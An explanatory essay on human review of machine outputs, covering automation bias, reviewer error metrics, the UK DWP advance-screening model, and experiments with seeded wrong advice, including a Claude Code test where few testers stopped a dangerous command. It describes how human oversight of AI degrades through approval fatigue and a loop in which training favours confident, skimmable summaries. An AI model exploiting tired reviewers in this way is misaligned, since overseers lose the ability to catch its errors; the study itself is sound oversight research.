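# Human review of automated system outputs: why people over-trust them and how expert evaluation should work

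## What a review of machine output consists of

In human review of automated outputs, a person checks what a machine recommends before the recommendation takes effect. Doctors check diagnoses that software suggests, recruiters check shortlists, and programmers check the commands that an AI agent proposes to run. The machine can be an AI system or a set of programmed rules. The reviewer can approve, change or reject the output. Organisations use reviewers mainly because they expect a person to notice when the machine is wrong.

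### One request, from data to decision

Universal Credit advances in the UK illustrate the whole process. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants who can't cover bills before their first payment can ask for an advance on it. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances in 2024/25, worth £0.8 billion, according to *Universal Credit Advances Model*, its public record of the software that screens these requests. DWP used to verify every new claimant's circumstances face to face before paying. *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) dates the software to 2021, after auditors had counted about 100,000 suspected fraudulent requests in the first eighteen months of online applications.

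The department trained a model on past requests and their outcomes. For each new request, the model uses the details of the claim to compute a probability of fraud. If the probability is low, the system normally pays automatically, though other fraud controls may still stop the payment. If it is high, the software refers the request to an official, who looks at all the available information and decides whether to pay. If the official refuses, the claimant can ask again or appeal in the usual way. Flagged claimants whom the official approves wait a median of one day longer than those paid automatically.

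The referral leads to a payment decision and is not a fraud investigation. A minister stated in a written answer of October 2026 that the department uses no AI to refer claims directly for investigation (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026).

The official sees no risk score and is not told that a model referred the request. The department also mixes in a control group of other requests, so being sent to the official does not by itself mean that a request is suspicious.

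### Where the reviewer can stand

A reviewer can judge a case without ever seeing the machine's output, which is called independent review. In cognitive forcing, the reviewer must commit to an answer before seeing the machine's, and may then revise it. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call this order "sequential". In "concurrent" designs, the reviewer sees the advice alongside the case from the start. For example, a benefits official would open the file and see "high risk" at the top of the screen.

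In other offices, the software drafts the refusal letter before an official gets involved, and the official only has to release it. The official can still read the whole file, but they start from the software's conclusion, and disagreeing with it takes more effort than agreeing.

The last possibility is that nobody checks the output until the claimant appeals. By then it has taken effect, so the person hearing the appeal is not a reviewer in the strict sense. Appeals also reveal only mistakes that hurt the claimant, since nobody appeals against an advance they should not have received. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy regulator, treats real-time oversight as the most consequential kind because a person can still step in before the harm occurs.

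Two reviewers may disagree, or a reviewer may disagree with the machine. In adjudication, another judge settles the disagreement.

The DWP official works close to independent review, but the model has still chosen most of the requests that the official sees.

### How reliance goes wrong

Suppose the department did put the score on the screen, and the model gave a high score to an honest claimant who had just lost a job. The official reads "high risk" and declines the claim without opening the bank statements. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of finding and weighing the evidence oneself. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) define it more loosely in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system.

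Over-reliance is following the machine when it is wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) treats it as a behaviour, regardless of how the person feels about the machine, so an official who has no faith in the model but signs because forty more files are waiting still over-relies. An official who accepts a correct score without reading it shows automation bias, a tendency that can lead to over-reliance, but makes no error that day. Under-reliance is the opposite failure, as when an official rejects a correct score and a fraudster gets the money.

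Linda Skitka, a psychologist who studied cockpit automation for NASA, divided the errors that come from automation bias another way. In *Automation*, she says a person makes an error of commission by following a machine's directive without verifying it, or despite contrary evidence. Declining the honest claimant because of the score is an error of commission. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem because the machine did not detect it, as when a fraudulent request gets a low score and the office pays it.

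In the DWP system, the second kind depends partly on how requests are routed, because officials cannot catch fraud in a request they are never sent. The control group shows some of what the model misses. But in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to MPs, Schofield (2025), the department's top civil servant, concedes that the department has no formal programme of random enquiries into advances and so cannot give precise figures for fraud.

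Some researchers define over-reliance more narrowly. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), the person answers first and then sees the advice, and over-reliance occurs only when they switch from a right answer to follow wrong advice. Switching from a wrong answer to follow correct advice is good reliance. Keeping the first answer despite contrary advice is good self-reliance if the answer was right and bad self-reliance if it was wrong. By this definition, an official who would have refused the honest claimant without seeing the score did not over-rely on it.

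The narrow definition comes closer to measuring how the machine changed the person's answer, but it requires a record of their first answer, which most offices don't keep. The broad definition requires only the machine's output, the final decision and the correct answer.

### The two-by-two table

Those three facts sort every reviewed output into one of four cells. "Approve" here always means approve the machine's output. In the benefit case the output is a warning, so approving it means refusing the money.

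| | Reviewer approves the output | Reviewer overrides the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Machine right** | *a*: correct decision | *b*: under-reliance |
| **Machine wrong** | *c*: over-reliance | *d*: error caught |

Three rates follow:

- The approval rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer lets through: (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*).
- The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer stops: *d* / (*c* + *d*).
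- The false override rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects or changes: *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Managers usually have the approval rate, because a computer log is enough to work it out. On its own it is close to useless. Take 1,000 outputs and a reviewer who approves 970 of them, a rate of 97%. Assume that each case has only two possible answers, so that overriding a wrong output always produces the right one. All four of these reviewers fit the description:

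| Reviewer | Wrong outputs | Wrong outputs stopped | Correct outputs overridden | Catch rate | False override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every error | 30 | 30 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Finds some errors | 100 | 30 | 0 | 30% | 0% | 70 |
| Overrides at random | 100 | 3 | 27 | 3% | 3% | 124 |
| Overrides only correct outputs | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0% | 3.1% | 60 |

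The first reviewer leaves no wrong decisions, while the last two leave more than the machine would have made alone. The gap between reviewers is even wider when the machine is less accurate. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) describes a machine that is right two times in three and a person who follows it two times in three. The final decisions are 100% accurate if every override falls on a wrong output, but only 33.3% accurate if every override falls on a correct one.

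In the table, the machine alone makes *c* + *d* wrong decisions, and there are *c* + *b* after review, so the review reduces errors only if *d* is larger than *b*. This is harder to achieve when the machine is more accurate. Suppose that 30 outputs in 1,000 are wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of them, or 18. The reviewer then has to override fewer than 18 of the 970 correct outputs, a false override rate below about 1.9%. If only 3 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer who catches the same share has to stay below about 0.2%.

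Counting errors in this way treats them as equally bad, and often they are not. Leaving an honest claimant without money for bills is a different harm from losing one advance of public money, and an organisation may reasonably accept many errors of one kind to avoid a few of the other.

The bigger practical problem is establishing when the machine was wrong, because filling in the table requires somebody to know the right answer independently of the reviewer. In the benefit case, the department's fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flagged request as a correct referral if the official then declined to pay it. That rule treats the machine as right exactly when the reviewer agrees with it, so cells *b* and *c* are empty by definition. The catch rate is therefore 100% and the false override rate is zero, however carelessly the officials work.

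Schofield reports that officials refused around 7,000 flagged requests over three years. None of the three rates can be calculated from that number. Outsiders can't calculate even the approval rate, because DWP won't disclose how widely it uses the model.

An independent answer can come from a later investigation or from a second person who judges the case blind. Seeding errors takes less work. The organisation places outputs it knows are wrong among the real ones and checks whether the reviewer stops them.

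### How a system comes to be biased

Some wrong outputs are random, but others repeatedly affect the same people. Inherited bias occurs when a system's data, target or design leads it to treat a group unfairly. A reviewer who looks at one file at a time may never see the pattern.

Bias can enter a model through past decisions used as labels, the "right answers" from which the model learns. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the department trained its algorithm on historical claimant data and fraud referrals. In an invented example, two groups each send in 1,000 requests, of which 20 are fraudulent. Officials have always been warier of the first group, so they check half of its requests but only a quarter of the second group's. They find 10 frauds in the first group and 5 in the second. A model trained on this record will score the first group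 as twice as risky, although the true rates are identical. If officials then check more of that group because of its scores, the next round of data will seem to confirm the scores.

Even if officials are fair, the label may be a poor proxy for what the organisation wants to predict. The department wants to predict fraud, but it records whether an official refused a request. DWP describes the same count as "confirmed to be fraudulent" in one place and as denied payment in another. An official might refuse a request because a document was missing or an answer made no sense, and these problems are more common among people with poor English or chaotic lives. A model that predicts refusals accurately would then flag such people because they struggle with paperwork.

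Some groups may also be missing, or nearly missing, from the data. A model trained on very few claimants of one kind has little information about them, so its errors will tend to cluster in that group. Gaps in the data that a department uses to check a model can hide an existing bias. DWP could test for bias on only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law, age, because too few of the flagged claimants had answered its optional equality questions. In evidence to MPs quoted by Trendall, Amnesty International argued that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

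Removing a sensitive fact from the inputs does not close these routes. DWP found that the model flagged non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, later accepted assurances that nationality is not a risk factor in the model, in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). Both can be true, because other details of a claim may correlate with nationality.

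Officials refused the flagged requests of both groups at equivalent rates. The model learned from decisions like theirs, so it may have the same biases. If it does, agreement between the officials and the model is weak evidence that either is right.

### Two standards of success

One standard is that the reviewer and the machine together must do better than the machine alone. It suits a system that could run without anyone, where adding a reviewer has to justify the expense and delay. The EDPS paper has a similar idea of "effective" oversight, in which the person's involvement must have a tangible, positive effect on outcomes, including fairness.

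The other test is whether the person and the tool together do at least as well as the person would alone. This suits a tool that an organisation gives to people who were already doing the job.

Neither standard implies the other. If officials working alone get 80 requests in 100 right, the model alone gets 90, and officials using the model get 85, then the model has helped the officials, but it would have done better without them. If instead the officials alone get 90 and the model alone gets 80, then officials using the model still do better than the model alone at 85, but the department would do better not to use the model.

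The two standards also penalise different mistakes. Reviewers improve on the machine alone if they catch more errors than they introduce. They improve on the unaided person if the machine's advice changes more wrong first answers to right ones than right ones to wrong, so a reviewer who ignores good advice does no worse than she would unaided. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this point about community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a chatbot's correct answer falls back on her training, supervisors and peers, while one who acts on a wrong answer may give the wrong dose.

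That argument depends on the old standard still being available. The DWP no longer requires the appointments at which staff once checked every new claimant. An official who distrusts the model can therefore overrule it on the requests it flags, but has no such check on the requests it does not flag.

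## Why people accept machine output: explanations from psychology and decision theory

With the risk score back on the screen, the benefits official can still open the claimant's bank statements with a click and has the authority to disagree. Researchers have given several explanations of why people in this position approve wrong outputs. Some describe a failing in the reviewer, while others describe a fairly sensible response to a good machine or to badly arranged incentives. It matters which is right because a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another. For example, telling reviewers how often the machine errs won't help someone who is too tired to read the file.

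### Attention

Researchers used to study complacency and automation bias separately. Complacency occurs when a person who is supposed to monitor an automated system stops watching it closely, while automation bias affects people who take advice from a machine. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and explained them with a single model based on attention. Complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. The automated task is the natural one to neglect because it continues without attention, whereas the manual tasks would stop.

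If this is right, reviewers should catch a smaller share of errors as their other work increases, even if the machine and their opinion of it stay the same.

Attention also helps to explain why people miss rare errors more often than common ones. Suppose a reviewer reads twenty files each morning. If one output in ten is wrong, a careful reviewer finds about two errors a day, and each is a reason to keep reading carefully. If one in 500 is wrong, the reviewer can expect to read for 25 mornings to find one error. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, cited earlier vigilance experiments and wrote that even highly motivated people cannot watch a source for more than about half an hour when very little happens. That figure comes from visual monitoring and may not apply to reading files, where each case differs from the last.

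Making reviewers do something with every output may not make them pay attention to it. Plants had long required operators to log instrument readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise click "approve" without noticing what they are approving.

She also warned against raising the machine's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. Seeded errors carry the same risk, though it is smaller if the organisation tells reviewers afterwards which errors it planted.

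### Trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and they have something to lose. They argue that people respond to technology socially, and that trust guides reliance when a machine is too complex to understand completely. For example, a benefits official who can't inspect a model's calculations relies on her impression of how good it is.

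When people's impression of a machine doesn't match its actual reliability, the mismatch leads to what Lee and See call misuse and disuse, which correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance. In one case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted an automated navigation system after it had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Experiments have also repeatedly found disuse, with people rejecting good advice.

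On this view, reviewers approve wrong outputs because they think the machine is more accurate than it is. Telling them its actual error rate should therefore make them more careful.

A reviewer can trust a machine exactly as much as its reliability warrants and still not know which outputs are wrong. Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time and she believes exactly that. If she has nothing else to go on, every output looks 95% likely to be correct, so she will approve all of them and catch no errors. To do better, she has to trust the machine more on some files than on others, which takes knowledge of the work.

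### Skill

Bainbridge's main argument is that automation takes away the practice that gives operators the knowledge they need. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and do the tasks they couldn't automate. These tasks require skills that operators used to maintain by doing the whole job.

In a process plant, she writes, an experienced operator moves the process to a new level with a few small adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Such skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner when he takes over. He also usually takes over when something has gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions.

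Judgement fades in a similar way. People recall knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. They also need to know its present state. Operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to step in quickly hasn't had that preparation. Similarly, an official who no longer assesses claims from scratch might gradually lose the sense of what an ordinary honest claim looks like.

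A review process may work well at first because the reviewers used to do the task themselves. Many of the people monitoring automated plants in 1983 had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that the systems were "riding on their skills", which later operators could not be expected to have. An organisation that tests its review process on people with this experience may learn little about how well it will work in ten years.

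Bainbridge has a second argument, which would apply even if nobody forgot anything. A computer can take more factors into account than a person, and do it faster, so the person cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. They can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. But if the organisation bought the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why the person's judgement of what is acceptable should override the computer's output. Bainbridge concludes that the person monitoring the computer has "an impossible task".

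This seems too strong as a general claim, because checking an answer is often much easier than producing it. A programmer can test code that she could not have written, and a reviewer can phone an employer to find out whether a claimant has lost a job. The argument works best when the reviewer has only the same data as the machine and no easy way to test the result.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, which carry out many steps with little human direction. It summarizes the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone using a coding agent must approve its commands, follow its plan and foresee what could go wrong, all while trying to get a task done. The agent also produces material faster than anyone can review it. Constant requests for permission lead to "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying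 close attention to what they approve. Users who learn a task with an agent from the start may never develop the skill to judge its work.

They also describe how weak review could make the machine itself worse:

1. A tired reviewer approves a plan because the summary reads well.
2. The developer treats the approval as a sign of success and trains the system on it.
3. Training then favours confident summaries that are easy to skim.
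4. The next reviewer has even less reason to stop and look.

This loop can arise without anyone intending it if the developer assumes an output is correct because a reviewer agreed with it, as DWP did when it treated a refused payment as proof that the referral was correct. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

They consider three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorise while a plan is still unfolding. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but argue that reading an explanation critically takes the same abilities they think agents erode, and that no interface can cure the fatigue of a long session. The third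 is that better-aligned systems will make vigilant oversight unnecessary. They answer that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on users' preferences rewards outputs people like, whether or not they have scrutinised them.

The first of these replies is persuasive up to a point, but the evidence doesn't fully support the slogan. Much of what Mitchell and colleagues cite concerns people who use AI to write or program, and some of it is developers' own accounts of losing focus. It does not show that overseeing a machine in itself makes people worse at overseeing. They may get worse simply because they do less of the work. If so, regular practice without the machine would help, and Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. We would need workplace records to measure how much skill reviewers lose.

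### Responsibility

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the image to the nearest human operator, who protects the technology by absorbing the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it.

One of her cases is the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No instrument in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from a different tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. A presidential commission described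 systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been a minor incident. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the clogged pipe where the accident began, and had chosen not to shut the reactor down.

In this case, the operators overrode an automatic system that was acting correctly, so it is not strictly an example of people accepting machine output. The crumple zone also describes who takes the blame after a failure, not why a reviewer let the failure through.

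An organisation's incentives can lead reviewers to accept machine output. If the reviewer takes the blame for a bad decision, the organisation loses less when the review fails, so it has less reason to pay for the time and information that a proper review needs. The reviewer then approves the output because she can do little else. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as an illusion of human control, in which people have the responsibility but not the agency to prevent harm. If this is the main problem, giving reviewers better evidence and the power to stop an output should help them catch more errors, but threatening them with blame should not.

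Some reviewers do deserve blame. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people follow the machine without consulting readily available contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. It associates the weak form with negligence. The official who never opens the bank statements shows the weak form. If she opens them, sees that the claimant is honest and still signs the refusal, she shows the strong form. The operators at Three Mile Island showed neither form in misjudging the water level, because they had no gauge that would have revealed their mistake.

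### Deference as a sound choice

A reviewer who is less accurate than the machine will sometimes approve wrong outputs even if she reasons perfectly, so these approvals don't always indicate the kinds of problems with the reviewer or the workplace discussed so far.

Suppose the machine is right 95% of the time and the reviewer, working alone, is right 85% of the time. Each case has two possible answers, and their errors are independent, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to err on a case because the machine did. In 10,000 cases:

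- both are right in 8,075 (95% × 85%)
- only the machine is right in 1,425 (95% × 15%)
- only the reviewer is right in 425 (5% × 85%)
- both are wrong in 75 (5% × 15%)

The reviewer and the machine disagree in 1,850 cases, and the machine is right in 1,425 of those, or about 77%. So when her answer differs from the machine's, she is probably the one who is wrong. If she always overrides the machine, the final decision is always her own answer, and accuracy drops from 95% to 85%. She would stop 425 of the 500 wrong outputs, a catch rate of 85%, but she would also replace 1,425 correct outputs with wrong answers. If she always defers, her catch rate is zero and 95% of the decisions are right.

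It is optimistic to assume that the reviewer's errors are independent of the machine's. Both may tend to err on the same cases, or the machine may have been trained on decisions made by people like her. The table keeps their accuracies at 95% and 85% and varies only how many of the machine's 500 errors the reviewer would also make.

| Machine errors the reviewer shares | Disagreements | Machine right when they disagree | Both wrong when they agree |
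|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 75% | 0% |
| 75 (independent errors) | 1,850 | 77% | 0.9% |
| 250 | 1,500 | 83% | 2.9% |
| All 500 | 1,000 | 100% | 5.6% |

As the reviewer's errors overlap more with the machine's, her disagreement becomes weaker evidence against the machine, and her agreement becomes less reassuring. If she would make every mistake the machine makes, she can't catch any of them. Even in the top row, where they never make the same mistake, the machine is right in three out of four disagreements, so with these two accuracies, no pattern of errors makes it sensible to override the machine every time she disagrees.

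Knowing when to override the machine can change the answer. Suppose that in 100 cases out of 1,000, the reviewer has a document that the machine never received. She gets 99 of those right and the machine gets 70. On the other 900, the machine gets 880 right and she gets 751. Overall, the machine is still 95% accurate and she is still 85% accurate. But if she follows her own judgement in the 100 cases and the machine in the rest, 979 decisions are right, and errors fall from the machine's 50 to 21.

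The best argument for having a person review the output of a very accurate machine is probably that she may have information the machine lacks. This argument is narrower than the usual one, because it applies only if she has that information and recognises when it matters. A reviewer who sees only the machine's inputs can still be useful if she knows which kinds of case it gets wrong. Otherwise her best policy may be to approve everything, and there is little point in employing her to do that.

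### When checking is worth the trouble

A reviewer can also look for more evidence before deciding. That takes time, so she should do it only when the expected benefit is larger than the cost. A simple rule is to check when

(chance of error) × (chance that checking finds it) × (loss from the error) > cost of checking.

Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, a check finds 60% of the errors, each error costs £500 and a check takes £8 of staff time. The expected benefit of a check is 0.05 × 0.6 × £500 = £15, so checking is worthwhile. If the machine improves until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, the benefit falls to £3 and checking is no longer worthwhile, except where an error would cost more than about £1,330. If the machine stays the same but the reviewers lose their skills and find only 20% of errors, the benefit is £5, which is also less than the cost of the check. Bainbridge's operators would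 have a reason to stop checking in either case.

The rule leaves out the harm a check can do. If checking also leads the reviewer to override 2% of correct outputs, then for every 100 outputs she stops 3 errors and creates 1.9. If each mistake of either kind costs £500, the net benefit is £5.50 per output, less than the £8 cost.

Reviewers may miss errors because they can't sustain attention or because they decide that checking isn't worth the time. Both explanations predict that reviewers will miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, so a low catch rate on a reliable machine is consistent with either. Raising the harm an error would cause might distinguish them, because reviewers who skip checks to save time should then check more, while reviewers who can't sustain attention will keep missing errors.

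More seriously, the rule works only if the person deciding whether to check cares about the whole loss. In the benefit case, the £500 loss falls on an honest claimant who can't pay the rent. For the official, the only consequence might be a complaint, which she would pay £20 to avoid. Her own expected benefit from checking is 60p, and checking takes twenty minutes that she could spend on her daily target, so she approves the refusal. Judged by her own interests, she has decided well, and perhaps so has the manager who set the target, since the manager doesn't bear the claimant's loss either.

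Making the official liable for the loss would help if she had the means to find errors but no reason to bother. It would do very little in a moral crumple zone, where she lacks the means. If checking finds only 2% of errors, even a £5,000 penalty makes a check worth £5 to her. She might find it easier to protect herself by passing every difficult file to somebody else.

Mitchell and colleagues would assign oversight of the machine to someone who does not benefit from approving its output. This removes one motive to approve, but the overseer still needs some reason to care about a loss that falls on other people.

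### Whether over-trust is enough

Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, compared the older explanations with 35 quantitative studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants in total. They dispute that over-trust alone explains automation bias, though they list trust and task complexity among the main factors. In a study of 223 dermatologists by Küper and colleagues, trust accounted for at most 24.1% of the variation in reliance. In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice lower when it appeared to come from an AI but still followed it. Tatasciore and Loft gave people feedback meant to match their trust to the system's reliability, but it did not help.

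Romeo and Conti give more weight to effort. People may follow a machine to save themselves work, whatever they think of it, and they do so more when its output is hard to verify. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, 93 people chose job candidates using an AI dashboard. Those who checked the recommendations more thoroughly made better choices. Warning participants that the system could be wrong made them check more, while stressing their responsibility had no significant effect. The checking rule would predict the effect of the warning, because a warning raises the apparent chance of error. The result for responsibility is harder to interpret, because an experimenter's reminder is very different from a real penalty.

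Other findings fit less well with the idea that reviewers calculate whether to accept an output. Romeo and Conti conclude that risk does not significantly influence automation bias, and that people over-rely on algorithms even for trivial personal choices. If people weighed the loss as the rule requires, higher stakes should make them more careful. However, the evidence on this is limited because the only experiment on risk in the review had 40 participants.

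Three of the studies found no automation bias. In one, Selten and colleagues gave 124 police officers recommendations that either matched or contradicted their professional judgement, and the officers tended to accept the ones that matched. The other two also point to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. If confirmation bias is the main mechanism, many reviewers who approve a wrong output would have made the same mistake without the machine. Romeo and Conti object that confirmation bias can't explain why some radiologists followed advice they rated poorly. The objection isn't decisive, since a radiologist can think little of an AI and still agree with it about a particular X-ray.

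The studies are poorly suited to settling this dispute because their most common measure of automation bias is the broad one, which counts any agreement with a wrong recommendation, regardless of what the person would have answered alone.

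## Experiments in which the machine is deliberately wrong or slanted

An experiment can show what people would have decided without the machine. Suppose a researcher shows 200 benefits officials the file of one honest claimant, and a randomly chosen 100 of them also see a false "high risk" score. Of those 100, 40 refuse the claim, compared with 15 of the other 100. Because random selection makes the two groups alike apart from chance, about 15 of the 40 would have refused anyway, and the false score accounts for the other 25. The broad measure of automation bias would count all 40 refusals.

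The size of the effect depends on what the comparison group sees. If the other 100 officials had seen a correct "low risk" score, perhaps only 5 would have refused, and the gap would have been 35 points. Ten of those points would be the benefit of a correct score, and 25 the harm of a false one. A researcher who only compares wrong advice with correct advice can measure the total gap but can't separate the two effects. Two of the medical experiments below have this problem.

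### Students in a flight simulator

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, set the pattern for later work by giving people the same task with and without a computer aid. Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They had to keep their aircraft's symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and press a button when a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 of these events in all.

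Half the students had an automated monitor that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers made it fail on twelve events. It stayed silent on six, and on the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The researchers had warned the students that the monitor could be wrong and told them that the other instruments were always right, so anyone in doubt could check another part of the screen.

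In Skitka's report to NASA, students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18 of the same six. These are errors of omission. The students with the monitor also made errors of commission, following an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

Aviation Today (2000) thought the disparity should "set off alarm bells" about cockpit design. But across all 100 events, the students with the monitor did better:

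| Average number of correct responses | With the monitor | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the monitor was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 events on which it was wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Each of the monitor's errors did much more harm than each correct output did good, but it was right far more often than it was wrong. At these rates, the students would have done better without it if it had been wrong on more than about a fifth of events. This assumes they would have kept following it just as readily, though they would probably have noticed the extra errors.

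An inflated opinion of the monitor probably doesn't explain these errors. On average, the students believed that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so telling them the true figure would have raised their trust. Their opinions did matter somewhat, because students who thought it gave wrong instructions more often also followed fewer of them. A heavy workload doesn't fully explain the errors either, since the students without the monitor had the same joystick task and missed almost nothing. The monitor may have led people to look at the gauges less.

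### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test on 27 radiologists. Each radiologist graded 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested grade that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

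| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was right, so a manager who watched these radiologists work with an accurate system could hardly tell the best from the worst. When 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, the very experienced group was about ten points ahead of the inexperienced one overall. If only 3% had been wrong and the radiologists had behaved the same way, the lead would have been about three points.

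The inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that overstated how suspicious an image was. In a clinic, this could lead to unnecessary tests for healthy women.

The fall from 80% to 20% combines the harm done by wrong suggestions with any benefit from correct ones, although people often quote it as the harm alone. The researchers acknowledged that they had not compared the results with radiologists reading without AI, Diagnostic Imaging reported, so the two effects cannot be separated. If the inexperienced group would have graded 70% of the images correctly alone, the wrong suggestions lowered their accuracy by about 50 points. If they would have graded only 45% correctly, the wrong suggestions lowered it by 25 points and the correct ones raised it by 35. A wrong grade also did not necessarily come from following the machine, because the scale has several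 categories and a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still choose the wrong one.

The machine can also mislead by missing something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of cases in which the AI missed a cancer. When the AI gave these false all-clears, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, and eye-tracking showed that they looked at such cases less. This suggests that some of them missed the cancer because they did not search carefully, which fits the view that automation bias is partly a problem of attention.

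Doctors might do better if they were taught about AI first. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three other physicians, who did not know which group anyone was in, graded the quality of the reasoning in the answers.

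Physicians given clean advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given corrupted advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with clean advice and 76.1% with corrupted advice.

These averages understate how much a wrong recommendation affected the physicians who read it. Only three of the six cases had corrupted recommendations, so if the two groups did equally well on the other three, the gap on the corrupted cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the physicians consulted ChatGPT. If the wrong recommendations had no effect on those who didn't, the gap among those who did was about 40 points. This estimate is rough because a physician who spotted one error might also have stopped trusting the uncorrupted recommendations.

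The trial shows that training does not make doctors immune to bad advice. Training may still help, since every participant had taken the course and untrained doctors might have done much worse. The trial had no group working without AI, so, like the radiologists' experiment, it can't separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of correct advice.

Anyone who uses advice sensibly will do worse when it is wrong than when it is right. To show that doctors rely on a machine too much, a researcher also has to know how good its advice usually is and how good the doctors are alone. Sánchez (2026) reviewed both experiments in *Augmentation or erosion?* and seems fair in concluding that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, which do not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

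### One dangerous command among many

A much larger experiment concerned a simpler task. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid professional testers, whom the company hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though the dangerous command would not run even if the tester approved it.

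Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Testers stopped it about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts.

The radiologists had to make a difficult judgement, whereas these testers mostly had to read a line of text and recognise an obvious danger, and many probably didn't read it.

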